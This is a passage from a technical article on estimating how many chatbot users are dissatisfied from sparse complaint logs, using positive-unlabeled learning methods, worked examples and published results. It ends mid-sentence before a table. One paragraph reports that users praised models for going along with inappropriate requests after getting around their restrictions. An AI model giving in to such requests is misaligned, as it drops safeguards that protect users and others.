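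Under SAR in general, a naive model can rank conversations in the wrong order. Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the running example are split evenly between code and factual questions. Suppose also that developers whose code doesn't work often write back because they need the assistant to fix it, while most people who get a useless factual answer look the fact up elsewhere.

| | Coding | Factual | All |
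|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,000 (20%) | 2,000 (40%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Share of dissatisfied users who complain | 25% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Complaints | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Complaint rate, which the naive model learns | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Complaint rate divided by 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 30% |

In this example, factual answers disappoint users twice as often as coding answers, but the naive model gives coding conversations a dissatisfaction score five times as high. This happens because dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to complain about a coding answer as about a factual one. The model ranks the two types in the wrong order whenever that ratio is above two.

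Dividing by the overall c = 0.1 turns the scores into plausible dissatisfaction rates but leaves them in the wrong order. The estimate is 50% for coding, where the true rate is 20%, and 10% for factual questions, where the true rate is 40%. The average of the two estimates, 30%, is correct, so an operator who checked it against a reliable figure for the whole log would not detect the error.

The complaints are also no longer a representative sample of the dissatisfied users. A model that flagged every coding conversation and nothing else would catch 250 of the 300 complaints (83%) but only 1,000 of the 3,000 dissatisfied users (33%).

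If all dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to complain, SCAR holds within each topic even though it fails for the log as a whole. Dividing the complaint rates of 5% and 1% by label frequencies of 0.25 and 0.025 then gives the correct dissatisfaction rates of 20% and 40%. But this requires knowing the label frequency for each topic, which can't be determined from the counts alone. The same 250 and 50 complaints would result if 2,500 coding users and 500 factual users were dissatisfied and 10% of each group complained. In that case SCAR would hold for the whole log, and dividing by 0.1 would be correct. The later sections on estimating c and on training with an unequal complaint propensity describe the extra information or assumptions that can distinguish these two cases.

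### When complaining depends on something unrecorded

SAR fails if the chance of a complaint depends on something the log doesn't record, such as the user's temperament or how much harm a failure caused. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) calls these cases selected not at random. In its example, someone moderately interested in a web page may "like" it on some days and not on others, depending on how much it appeals to them at the time, even though the page's recorded features stay the same.

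In such cases, the equation for the naive model still holds, because e(x) can be an average over whatever is unrecorded. If half of the dissatisfied coding users are outspoken and complain 45% of the time, and the other half are reserved and complain 5% of the time, the average is 25%. An operator who knew this average could divide the 5% complaint rate among all coding users by it and get the correct dissatisfaction rate of 20%. But the operator's figure for the average is likely to come from a different group of people or a different period, and the operator may be unable to tell from the log that the average has changed.

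This can go wrong when severe failures draw more complaints than mild ones. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 dissatisfied coding users had severe failures and 55% of them complained, while the other 600 had mild failures and 5% of them complained. This gives 220 + 30 = 250 complaints, so the average propensity is 25%, as before. The operator then improves the assistant, which prevents half of the severe failures and leaves those 200 users satisfied. In the next 5,000 coding conversations, 800 users are dissatisfied and 110 + 30 = 140 complain. Dividing 140 by the old 25% gives 560 dissatisfied users, so the operator concludes that dissatisfaction has fallen by 44%, when it has fallen by 20%. The estimate is wrong because the improvement removed 200 of the users most likely to complain, which lowered the average propensity to 17.5%.

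Complaints would also give a misleading picture of what usually goes wrong. In the first period, 88% of complaints concern severe failures, but only 40% of dissatisfied users experienced one.

### Why even SCAR is "missing not at random"

Statisticians divide missing data into three kinds. Values are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the data, as when a computer loses a random tenth of all survey forms. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on what the researchers recorded, such as the respondent's age. They are missing not at random if that chance depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the recorded information. Income is a common example, if rich people are less willing to report theirs.

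PU researchers borrowed the terms SCAR and SAR from this scheme, but use them differently. In a log of complaints, the missing value is D. The operator learns D only when a user complains, which happens only if D = 1, so whether D is observed depends on D itself. Bekker and colleagues point out that this makes all PU labeling mechanisms, including SCAR, missing not at random. The "random" in SCAR applies only within the dissatisfied group.

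The difference matters because many standard remedies require some known cases of both kinds. If values of D were missing completely at random and the operator knew 300 of them, about 90 would be dissatisfied and 210 satisfied at α = 0.3, and the operator could estimate α directly from the sample. In the complaint log, all 300 known cases are dissatisfied. When values are missing at random, a common remedy is to give more weight to known cases whose values were unlikely to be known, so that they also represent similar cases with missing values. This can't work unchanged here, because there are no known satisfied users to represent the others.

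### A statistical test of SCAR

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, designed a test to help people decide whether they need a method that allows for SAR. Using one unnecessarily takes longer and can reduce accuracy. On seven datasets where SCAR held, a representative SAR method took about 3 to 14 times as long as a representative SCAR method. It was less accurate on four datasets, more accurate on two and equally accurate on one. The largest difference was on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where the SAR method's accuracy was 71.8% and the SCAR method's was 81.0%.

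The test checks whether complaints have the same feature distribution as all dissatisfied conversations, which is true exactly when SCAR holds. The operator can't compare the two directly, because most dissatisfied conversations are hidden among the silent ones, so the operator first has to guess which those are. The test also requires a value for the dissatisfaction rate α. The steps below use an example with 10,000 conversations, 300 complaints and α = 0.3, which gives c = 0.1.

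1. Train a naive model and use it to score the 9,700 silent conversations.
2. Take the 2,700 with the highest scores and add the 300 complaints. These 3,000 conversations are the estimated dissatisfied group, and their number matches α.
3. Measure how much the features of the 300 complaints differ from the features of all 3,000.
4. Make up complaints for which SCAR is true. Give each of the 3,000 conversations a pretend complaint with probability 0.1, and measure how much the conversations with pretend complaints differ from the whole 3,000. Repeat this many times (300 in the experiments).
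5. Count how often the pretend complaints differ from the group at least as much as the real ones do. If this happens less than 5% of the time, reject SCAR.

The researchers tried four ways to measure the difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions for a given feature. The test adds up these gaps across the features. The second measure is how far the AUC of a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart rises above the 0.5 expected by chance. The other two are versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one treating the features as independent and the other accounting for their correlations.

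They ran the test on four tabular datasets, three image datasets and two synthetic ones. Since they knew the true classes, they could choose the labeling mechanism. When they made SCAR true, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and classifier versions rejected it no more than 5% of the time on each of the seven real datasets, as they should. The two Kullback–Leibler versions exceeded 5% on two and three datasets respectively, and one of them rejected SCAR every time on a banknote dataset.

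The results varied widely when SCAR was made false. The table shows how often the recommended version of the test rejected SCAR on three of the datasets. The propensity depended on one feature in the first mechanism and on the same combination of features that predicted the class in the second.

| Dataset | One feature, weak dependence | One feature, stronger dependence | Combination, weak dependence | Combination, stronger dependence |
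|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 24% | 74% | 95% | 100% |
| Banknote | 100% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Segment | 40% | 95% | 6% | 30% |

On the Segment data, the test failed to detect the weak version of the second mechanism 94% of the time. Its 6% rejection rate is barely higher than expected if SCAR were true. A failure to reject may therefore mean that SCAR holds, or that the sample was too small or the dependence too weak to detect. Teisseyre and colleagues warn that missing a violation of SCAR is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting SCAR, because methods built on SCAR may fail when it is false, whereas methods for SAR remain valid when SCAR is true.

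There is also no difference for the test to detect if complaining depends only on unrecorded factors that are unrelated to the recorded features. For example, if outspoken and reserved users ask the same kinds of question and are equally often dissatisfied, e(x) is constant. The complaints then match the dissatisfied conversations on every recorded feature, even though most come from outspoken users.

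#### How far the test can be trusted on a complaint log

The theoretical guarantee against false rejections assumes that the estimated dissatisfied group matches the true one. This is roughly true if the features separate satisfied from dissatisfied conversations well, but in a conversation log they may not. The detectors that Saito and colleagues tested missed much of the dissatisfaction even when given the user's next message.

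The two-topic example shows what happens when the features do not separate the classes. Suppose topic is the only recorded feature. The naive model gives every coding conversation a higher score than every factual one, so all 2,700 silent conversations that the test selects are about code. The estimated dissatisfied group contains 2,950 coding conversations and 50 factual ones. Factual questions make up 17% of the real complaints but less than 2% of this group, so the test rejects SCAR.

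This verdict is correct, but it is based on the false premise that every dissatisfied factual user complained. The test would give the same verdict if SCAR were true. As the section on recorded features showed, the same complaints could have come from 2,500 dissatisfied coding users and 500 dissatisfied factual users, with 10% of each group complaining. The total number of dissatisfied users is 3,000 in both cases, so α and every other input to the test are the same.

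No other test could do better with this information. If the operator knows α and therefore c, SCAR contradicts the log only when some kind of conversation has a complaint rate above c, because SCAR would then require more than 100% of those users to be dissatisfied. This check is easy and worth running. If c is 0.1 and 15% of a large group of conversations about travel contain complaints, either SCAR is false or c is too low. In the two-topic example the rates are 5% and 1%, so the check finds no contradiction. Any test that goes further has to assume something about how well the features separate the two classes.

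Two other limitations matter for complaints. The published experiments used label frequencies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and complaint logs may have much lower ones. Teisseyre and colleagues also give a lower bound on the chance that every silent example the test selects belongs to the labeled class. The bound is 89% when the test selects 4 of 84 examples, but practically zero when it selects 2,700 of 9,700. They note that it weakens when c is small and α is large.

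The operator also has to supply α, which is usually what they hoped to learn. Setting it too high puts satisfied users in the estimated dissatisfied group and often makes the test reject a true assumption. Operators should run the test with several plausible values of α and distrust a result that changes between them.

### What conversation logs show about who complains

SCAR fails under one common coding rule, and no test is needed to show this. If only written complaints count, a user who sends one message and leaves can't complain, so e(x) is zero for every conversation with a single user message. About a third of the conversations in the logs that Nam and colleagues studied were like this. Unless all of these users were satisfied, the propensity isn't constant. The probabilistic gap assumption fails too, because e(x) stays at zero however bad the response was. The operator can't correct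 for the missing complaints by dividing by e(x), since it is zero, and can only learn about these users from some other source.

In longer conversations, the evidence is harder to read. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labeled all the user messages after the first in about 110 conversations. The conversations came from two public collections. People contributed to LMSYS while comparing and rating chatbots, and to WildChat by using a free chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs. Most of the feedback was negative, and the researchers counted four kinds of it: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, correcting an error, and asking for something the response had left out. This is how many messages contained feedback:

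| Position of the user's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

These shares are far higher than the one Peng and colleagues found, with their annotating model classing 82% of follow-up messages in WildChat as neutral. The coding rule probably accounts for much of the difference. Liu and colleagues count a request like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, but another annotator might treat it as the next step in the task. The hand-labeled sample from WildChat was also very small.

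In LMSYS, the share of messages with feedback rises from 58% for the second message to 96% from the fifth on. The observed rate is the product of the propensity and the dissatisfaction rate, so this rise doesn't show that users become more willing to complain. Users who have already put effort into several messages may be readier to object, or users who got what they wanted may have left, so that those who remain are mostly people with an unsolved problem. SCAR is compatible with the second explanation but not with the first.

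The same ambiguity affects the findings about prompts. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that led to negative feedback, 1,000 that led to positive feedback and 1,000 random ones from each collection. They scored the prompts on seven criteria, such as whether the request was specific and whether it described a real-world problem. The average scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Random prompts | Prompts that led to negative feedback | Prompts that led to positive feedback |
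|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 0.311 | 0.231 | 0.181 |
| WildChat | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.331 |

In LMSYS, the prompts that preceded negative feedback were weaker than average. This may be because vague requests get worse answers or because people who write them are quicker to object. Only the second explanation would violate SCAR. WildChat does not show this pattern, so an operator should be wary of using another service's complaint propensity, even if both services use the same coding rule.

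In both collections, the prompts that preceded positive feedback were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read examples, they found that users often praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request, and many of the weak prompts in LMSYS were attempts to get around a model's restrictions. If an operator treats praise as the labeled class, SCAR holds only if all satisfied users are equally likely to give praise, and these examples suggest that users who have just talked a model out of a refusal are unusually likely to do so. Refusals themselves did not seem to attract unusual amounts of either kind of feedback. They made up less than 3% of responses, and within each collection their share was about the same in the negative, positive and random samples.

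These comparisons use the language model GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. On the fully hand-labeled conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. With such a detector, a complaint enters the data only if the user writes it and the detector recognizes it. Even if users complained completely at random, a detector that recognizes "that's wrong" more easily than a polite rephrasing would make the propensity vary with the user's writing style.

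#### Training on conversations that drew complaints

Liu and colleagues also tested whether negative feedback identifies the conversations a model can learn most from. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to 20,000 prompts that had led to negative feedback and to 20,000 random ones, then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new responses. In another version, GPT-4o-mini saw the user's feedback before writing the new response. For comparison, they also trained directly on the feedback with KTO, a method that makes responses with positive feedback more likely and those with negative feedback less likely.

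They evaluated the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores for training on WildChat data:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Verdicts only (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
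| New responses to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New responses to prompts that drew negative feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the feedback in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The fourth row beats the third only for Vicuna on MT-Bench, so complaints don't reliably mark the most instructive conversations. The pattern was similar with LMSYS data, where choosing prompts that had drawn negative feedback helped Vicuna on MT-Bench, hurt Mistral slightly, and made no detectable difference on WildBench. Showing GPT-4o-mini the feedback raised three of the four MT-Bench scores above those for random prompts, but significantly lowered all four WildBench scores.

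The experiment doesn't measure which users complain, and most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model, whichever prompts are used. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are precise, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. That could explain why responses written with the feedback in view did badly. It doesn't explain why Mistral also scored lower on WildBench after training on prompts that had drawn negative feedback in WildChat, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those responses without seeing the feedback. Vague prompts aren't a good explanation either, because the WildChat prompts that drew negative feedback were no weaker than random ones.

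## Setting the share of dissatisfied users who complain

To estimate dissatisfaction from complaints, an operator needs a value for c, the share of dissatisfied users who complain. The number of complaints alone doesn't determine c. Some methods estimate it from the log, but only by adding an assumption about what dissatisfied conversations look like.

### What the complaint rates rule out

The earlier log has 250 complaints in 5,000 coding conversations and 50 in 5,000 factual ones. If SCAR holds, dividing each topic's number of complaints by c gives its number of dissatisfied users.

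| c | Dissatisfied coding users | Dissatisfied factual users | Dissatisfaction rate (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 (5%) | 50 (1%) | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1,000 (20%) | 200 (4%) | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2,500 (50%) | 500 (10%) | 30% |
| 0.05 | 5,000 (100%) | 1,000 (20%) | 60% |

All four rows fit the log equally well. The table stops at 0.05 because, under SCAR, c must be at least as high as the complaint share in every group of conversations, apart from chance variation in small groups.

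*An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2019) notes in its appendix that, without any assumptions, the proportion can be anything from 0% to 100%. The SCAR assumption narrows the range here to between 3% and 60%, which is still too wide to be much use.

Most estimators set c, the share of dissatisfied users who complain, equal to the highest complaint share found in any kind of conversation. This gives the highest dissatisfaction rate that fits both the log and SCAR, the assumption that all dissatisfied users are equally likely to complain. The rate is correct only if everyone in that kind of conversation was dissatisfied.

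### Which assumptions are credible for conversations

The survey by Bekker and Davis lists four assumptions that make c estimable under SCAR. Each is weaker than the one before.

The strongest assumption is that the classes are separable, meaning that satisfied and dissatisfied conversations never have the same features. This isn't credible for an assistant, because the same answer to the same question will please one user and annoy another. *UXBench* found that even people with customer-service experience often guessed wrong about which responses would satisfy the user.

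The share can be estimated if one recognizable subgroup is entirely dissatisfied, even if the classes overlap elsewhere. The subgroup must be definable by a few recorded features, such as "coding request" and "response cut off halfway." A log may well contain a subgroup close to this, particularly if the operator records technical failures. But these failures may be rare, and a subgroup of 40 conversations gives a poor estimate of a complaint rate.

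A looser version lets any function of the features pick out the dissatisfied cases. For example, a classifier might combine twenty weak signs of trouble into a score, and every user who scores above some threshold might be dissatisfied. This is more plausible than a subgroup defined by two or three features, but it still requires some kind of response that satisfies nobody.

The weakest of the four is irreducibility, which means that the satisfied conversations are not a mixture containing the dissatisfied ones. If p is the chance that a conversation with given features left the user dissatisfied, irreducibility requires p to get arbitrarily close to 1 for some conversations. If one user in five is satisfied with even the worst kind of response, p peaks at 0.8 and irreducibility fails. With plenty of data, an estimator that relies on irreducibility then gives 0.8c instead of c. For example,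 if c is 0.1 and α is 30%, it estimates c as 0.08 and α as 37.5%.

An error of that size may be tolerable, but if the recorded features are so uninformative that p never exceeds 0.4, the same estimator gives an α of 75%. The operator can't find the highest value of p from the complaints, because they show only the product c × p.

Whichever assumption the operator chooses, the features must not include the complaint itself. Suppose x contains the user's follow-up messages, and the coding rule counts "that's wrong" as a complaint. The complaint share among users who wrote those words is then 100%, so the estimate of c is 1. SCAR fails by construction, because a dissatisfied user who wrote those words was certain to complain and one who wrote nothing was certain not to. Leaving out the user's reaction avoids this problem but makes the four assumptions harder to satisfy, because the request and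 response contain much less information about whether the user was satisfied.

### Averaging the scores of held-out complaints

Elkan and Noto proposed the simplest estimator. The operator trains a naive model on part of the log, scores the complaints in the rest, and takes the average score as the estimate of c. To illustrate it, they drew 500 positive and 1,000 negative points from two bell-shaped distributions and labeled 20% of the positives. The average score of 20 held-out labeled points was 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2.

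A perfect naive model gives each conversation a score of c × p, where p is the chance of dissatisfaction among all users whose conversations have the same features. Elkan and Noto's proof sets p to 1 for a conversation with a complaint, because that user was certainly dissatisfied. But other users whose conversations have the same features may have been satisfied, so p can be below 1. The average score of the conversations with complaints is therefore c multiplied by their average p, which equals c only if the classes are separable.

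In the two-topic log, suppose that topic is the only feature. The naive model gives coding conversations a score of 5% and factual ones a score of 1%, so the average over the 300 complaints is

(250 × 5% + 50 × 1%) / 300 = 4.3%.

Dividing the overall complaint rate of 3% by 4.3% gives a dissatisfaction rate of 69%. This can't be right under SCAR, because it implies about 5,770 dissatisfied users among the 5,000 who asked for code.

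Elkan and Noto also considered estimating c as the highest score in the held-out data, since a perfectly accurate score cannot exceed c. This method requires p to be 1 for only one kind of conversation. They rejected it because it relies on a single example and so varies too much from sample to sample.

### Looking for the group that complains most

A method called TIcE, for "tree induction for c estimation," keeps the idea of a maximum but takes it over groups. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data through Decision Tree Induction*, start from the bound described above. For any group A, SCAR gives

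Pr(C = 1 | A) = c × Pr(D = 1 | A) ≤ c,

with equality if everyone in A was dissatisfied. TIcE searches for the group that gives the highest bound:

1. Divide the log at random into five parts.
2. Use one part to grow a decision tree, which splits the conversations again and again by their features, looking for groups with a high complaint share.
3. Measure the complaint share of those groups in the other four parts, and subtract a margin for chance that is larger for smaller groups.
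4. Keep the highest result. Repeat with each part in turn and average the five results.
5. Run the whole procedure again, using the first estimate of c to calculate a tighter margin.

The search and the measurement use separate data. When a group is chosen for its many complaints, chance has usually raised the number, so measuring on the same data would inflate the estimate.

Bekker and Davis tested TIcE on 11 datasets with known classes. They hid labels at random, leaving between 10% and 90% of the labeled class visible. TIcE's estimate of α was off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.27 for Elkan and Noto's average score. If 30% of an operator's users are dissatisfied, an error of 0.09 means an estimate of 21% or 39%.

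The margin for chance can cause larger errors when few people complain. Suppose a log of 10,000 conversations has 300 complaints, SCAR holds with c = 0.1, and the best group TIcE can find has 400 conversations, all dissatisfied. The complaint share in this group is 10%, equal to c. But under the published formulas, the margin lowers the final estimate to about 0.046, which gives a dissatisfaction rate of 65% instead of 30%. A larger log with the same proportions would reduce the margin.

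Other researchers derive similar bounds differently. For any rule that flags conversations, they divide the share of the log that it flags by the share of complaints that it flags. Under SCAR, this ratio is at least α, because the rule flags the same share of all dissatisfied conversations as of complaints, and may flag some satisfied ones too. The survey prints this inequality the wrong way round. The operator wants the rule with the smallest ratio, because it gives the tightest upper bound on α.

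### Subtracting the complaints from the log

*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) introduced KM1 and KM2, two versions of a method that estimates how many conversations resembling the complaints can be removed from the log before the number of some kind of conversation would have to fall below zero.

In the two-topic log, five in six complaints are about code, so under SCAR five in six dissatisfied users are coding users. If α were 60%, 6,000 users would be dissatisfied, and removing the 5,000 coding users among them would leave no coding conversations. If α were 70%, 5,833 coding conversations would have to be removed, but the log has only 5,000, so 70% must be too high.

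Real conversations have many features, and few are exactly alike, so counting them by type doesn't work. The method instead uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, to represent each distribution as a point in a space with many dimensions. For each guess at α, it subtracts the complaints in the corresponding proportion and measures how far the remainder is from any genuine distribution. This distance stays near zero while the guess is low enough, and the estimate is the value at which the distance begins to rise.

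On a dataset of spam and ordinary email, KM2's average error was 0.111 with 400 examples and 0.043 with 1,600, compared with 0.186 and 0.139 for Elkan and Noto's estimator. When Bekker and Davis ran experiments for TIcE, KM2's average error was 0.10. It was usually the most accurate method, but when only 10% of the labeled class had labels, its estimates sometimes moved too far toward 0.5. It was also too slow for large datasets, so they ran it on samples of at most 2,000 examples. At a complaint rate of 3%, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 60 complaints.

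Neural networks don't remove the need for this step. *PUe* (2026) trains deep networks on labeled examples that are a biased sample of their class and corrects for the bias, but it follows the convention of treating the class prior as known. An operator using it would still have to supply α.

### What happens when the loudest group isn't typical

All of these estimators assume SCAR, which did not hold in the two-topic example as originally described. In that example, 25% of dissatisfied coding users complained, but only 2.5% of dissatisfied factual users did. The true values were c = 0.1 and α = 30%.

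Suppose the log also records whether the assistant's code ran, and in 400 coding conversations it didn't. All 400 users were dissatisfied, and 100 of them complained. This is the kind of subgroup required for the estimators, and its complaint share is 25%. Setting c to 0.25 gives an estimated dissatisfaction rate of 0.03 / 0.25 = 12%, or 1,200 dissatisfied users, but the actual number was 3,000.

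The estimate for coding is correct, since 250 / 0.25 = 1,000. All of the error comes from the factual conversations, where the method estimates 200 dissatisfied users instead of 2,000. An operator relying on that estimate would conclude that factual answers almost never disappoint users.

The estimates also depend heavily on which features the operator happens to record:

| Recorded features | Highest complaint share | Elkan and Noto's average score |
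|---|---|---|
| Topic only | c = 0.05, α = 60% | c = 0.043, α = 69% |
| Topic, and whether the code ran | c = 0.25, α = 12% | c = 0.10, α = 30% |

The bottom right-hand cell is correct only because two errors happen to cancel in this example. Many complaints come from kinds of conversation that also satisfied people, which makes the average score too low, but most complaints come from the topic with more vocal users, which pushes the score back up.

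These figures leave out TIcE's margin for chance. With it, TIcE would estimate c at about 0.16 and α at about 19% in a log of this size. The margin shrinks as the log grows, so more data would move the estimate of α further from the true value, toward 12%.

A method that searches for the highest complaint share tends to find people who are unusually ready to complain. If some group of these people is entirely dissatisfied, the method applies that group's label frequency to everyone, which makes c too high and α too low. If no group is entirely dissatisfied, the overlap between the classes biases both estimates in the opposite direction. An operator who doesn't know which bias is larger can't treat either estimate as an upper or lower bound.

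### An alternative to finding an entirely dissatisfied group

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are statistically independent within one of the classes. For example, among satisfied users, long responses might be as common for questions about recent events as for other questions.

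Here is an invented log of 10,000 conversations in which that is true. SCAR holds, with 3,000 dissatisfied users and 300 complaints.

| | Recent events, long response | Recent events, short response | Other topic, long response | Other topic, short response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 120 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Whole log | 1,340 | 860 | 1,860 | 5,940 |
| After removing 1,000 dissatisfied users | 940 | 760 | 1,660 | 5,640 |
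| After removing 3,000 dissatisfied users | 140 | 560 | 1,260 | 5,040 |

The operator guesses a number of dissatisfied users and removes that many conversations, divided among the four columns in the same proportions as the complaints. With a guess of 1,000, long responses make up 55% of the remaining conversations about recent events and 23% of the others. The two features are still related, so some dissatisfied users must remain. With a guess of 3,000, long responses make up 20% of both groups. No other possible guess makes the features independent, so α is 30%.

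No column in this log contains only dissatisfied users. An operator who estimated c from the column with the highest complaint share, 120 out of 1,340, would get a c of 0.09 and an α of 33.5%.

The new assumption requires both features to differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users but be unrelated among satisfied users. In real logs, most features are related because they vary with the topic. Hirose and colleagues therefore offer a version that only requires the two features to be independent after accounting for other recorded features. The method still requires complaints that represent all dissatisfied users, so it would not fix the two-topic example.

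An advantage of assuming independence is that the assumption can be partly checked. Hirose and colleagues provide a statistical test of independence that works without knowing anyone's class, and they note that irreducibility is generally difficult to verify. The test needs more detailed features than the two in the table. With only four columns, the operator uses all the available information to choose α and has none left to test the assumption.

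### Estimating dissatisfaction without SCAR

Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, tried to estimate α, the share of unlabeled examples that belong to the labeled class, when some kinds of cases are more likely to be labeled than others. In medicine, their field, doctors diagnose severe cases more often than mild ones. For a complaint log, α is the share of silent users who were dissatisfied, so the operator has to include the users who complained to get the overall dissatisfaction rate.

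PULSNAR builds on PULSCAR, a simpler method for data where SCAR holds. PULSCAR trains a classifier to distinguish complaints from silences and draws a smooth curve of how the scores are distributed in each group. It then scales up the complaint curve until it touches the silence curve, because a higher curve would imply a negative number of satisfied users at some score. In a simulation where 10% of the unlabeled examples belonged to the labeled class, PULSCAR's estimate was 10.68%.

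To drop SCAR, PULSNAR first divides the complaints into types:

1. Train a classifier on complaints and silences, and note which features it relies on most.
2. Group the complaints into clusters using those features, giving more weight to the more important ones.
3. Run PULSCAR on each cluster separately, comparing its complaints with all the silences.
4. Add up the estimates.

The idea is that SCAR may hold within each type of complaint even if it fails overall. In the main simulation, each dataset had 2,000 labeled examples, 400 from each of five types, and 6,000 unlabeled ones. The hidden members of the labeled class were split among the five types in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16. Kumar and Lambert varied the hidden members' share of the unlabeled data from 1% to 50% and generated 40 datasets for each setting. Only PULSNAR's estimates were close to the true share throughout. On six real datasets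 with biased labels, the methods that assume SCAR usually underestimated the share once it reached 15%.

The ranking of methods in these comparisons also depends heavily on the data. TIcE did well in Bekker and Davis's tests, but in Kumar and Lambert's simulations it overestimated the hidden share in every setting, including those where SCAR held. Kumar and Lambert had deliberately made the classes hard to tell apart, which probably left TIcE without a pure group to find. In both papers, the researchers' own method ranked at or near the top. Bekker and Davis warn in their survey that most such comparisons use artificial data under idealized conditions, so it remains unclear which method is best in practice.

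PULSNAR is also fast. On 5,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled examples, it took 14 minutes to produce estimates for seven settings. TIcE took almost 12 hours, and the program for KM1 and KM2 crashed.

#### Would it work on complaints?

Conditions in the simulations were much more favorable than in a complaint log. When 20% of the unlabeled examples belonged to the labeled class, 400 of the 439 members of the most visible type had labels (91%), as did 400 of the 1,019 members of the least visible type (39%). In the hardest setting, about a fifth of the least visible type had labels. By comparison, only one dissatisfied factual user in 40 complains in the two-topic example.

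PULSNAR still needs something like an entirely dissatisfied group, and it needs one for each type of complaint. Suppose it correctly separates the 250 coding complaints from the 50 factual ones. Of the coding complaints, 40% come from the group whose code didn't run, and that group contains 300 silent users. If these 300 are 40% of the silent dissatisfied coding users, there are 750 such users, which is correct. But if the operator knows only the topic of the factual conversations, the method can scale up the factual complaints until it counts all 4,950 silent factual users as dissatisfied. Adding the 750 silent coding users and the 300 users who complained gives 6,000 dissatisfied users, twice the true number.

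Kumar and Lambert describe further limits. Hidden cases need counterparts among the labeled ones, so the estimate would omit any kind of failure that nobody complains about. The operator also has to know in advance whether SCAR holds, because if it does, PULSNAR may split one type of complaint into two nearly identical clusters and count the same silent users twice. Letting the program choose the number of clusters doesn't rule this out, since it always chooses at least two. As the previous section explained, an operator often can't tell from the log whether SCAR holds.

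Some evidence suggests that the approach works outside simulations. Kumar and Lambert report that they had earlier used it to estimate how many patients had harmed themselves without the hospital recording it under the proper code. A review of patients' charts confirmed PULSNAR's estimate, while PULSCAR's was too low. Reading conversations in which users gave no feedback would be a much weaker check for an operator than chart review.

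### Evidence from outside the complaint data

Because the estimators are fragile, the operator should look for other information about c. In their survey, Bekker and Davis suggest taking the class prior from domain knowledge, previous studies or a smaller dataset with labels for both classes.

Experts' estimates can be reasonably accurate. Elkan and Noto, who were experts on a specialized protein database, expected about 10% of their unlabeled records to belong in it, and a hand count found about 7%. But there is no reason to think that people who run an assistant have an equally good sense of how many silent users were unhappy.

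Label frequencies from studies of under-reporting in other fields probably don't carry over to chatbots. The survey mentions research showing that self-reports may underestimate smoking by up to 47%, and gives smoking during pregnancy as an example of a stigmatized habit. An underestimate of 47% corresponds to a label frequency of about 0.53. The people in those studies were asked directly and had a reason to hide the answer. Most chatbot users have nothing to hide, but nobody asks them, and complaining takes effort.

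Another sign of dissatisfaction in the same log can give an upper bound on c. In the study by Nam and colleagues, tone analysis classed 7% of turns as negative, and hand labels suggest that about 85% of these were classed correctly, or roughly 6% of all turns. Developers pressed a feedback button on only 0.6% of turns. Even if every press had been a thumbs-down, the label frequency c for thumbs-down presses would have been at most about 10%. The true figure is probably well below that, because some presses were thumbs-up and some dissatisfied developers showed no sign of it in their messages.

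This ceiling applies to one button in one company's internal tool. An operator who also counts written complaints will have a higher c, and people who use an assistant at work may behave differently from the general public. But the calculation is easy to repeat on any log. If an operator counts only thumbs-down presses and finds 300 in a log of 10,000 conversations, and a careful reading of users' messages shows at least 1,500 dissatisfied users, then c is at most 0.2 and α is at least 0.15. Unlike the estimators, this calculation doesn't require SCAR.

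The most direct way to measure c is to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, then check what share of the dissatisfied ones had complained. Users who ignore the question can bias the estimate.

### Reporting results for a range of values

Unless the operator has measured c directly, using a single value makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With 300 complaints in 10,000 conversations, an operator who assumes c = 0.1 gets a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2,670 to 3,330 dissatisfied users, but this accounts only for chance variation in the number of complaints. Raising c from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the estimate from 6,000 to 1,200.

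It is better still to let c differ between kinds of conversation. This table shows the overall dissatisfaction rate in the two-topic log for several pairs of label frequencies:

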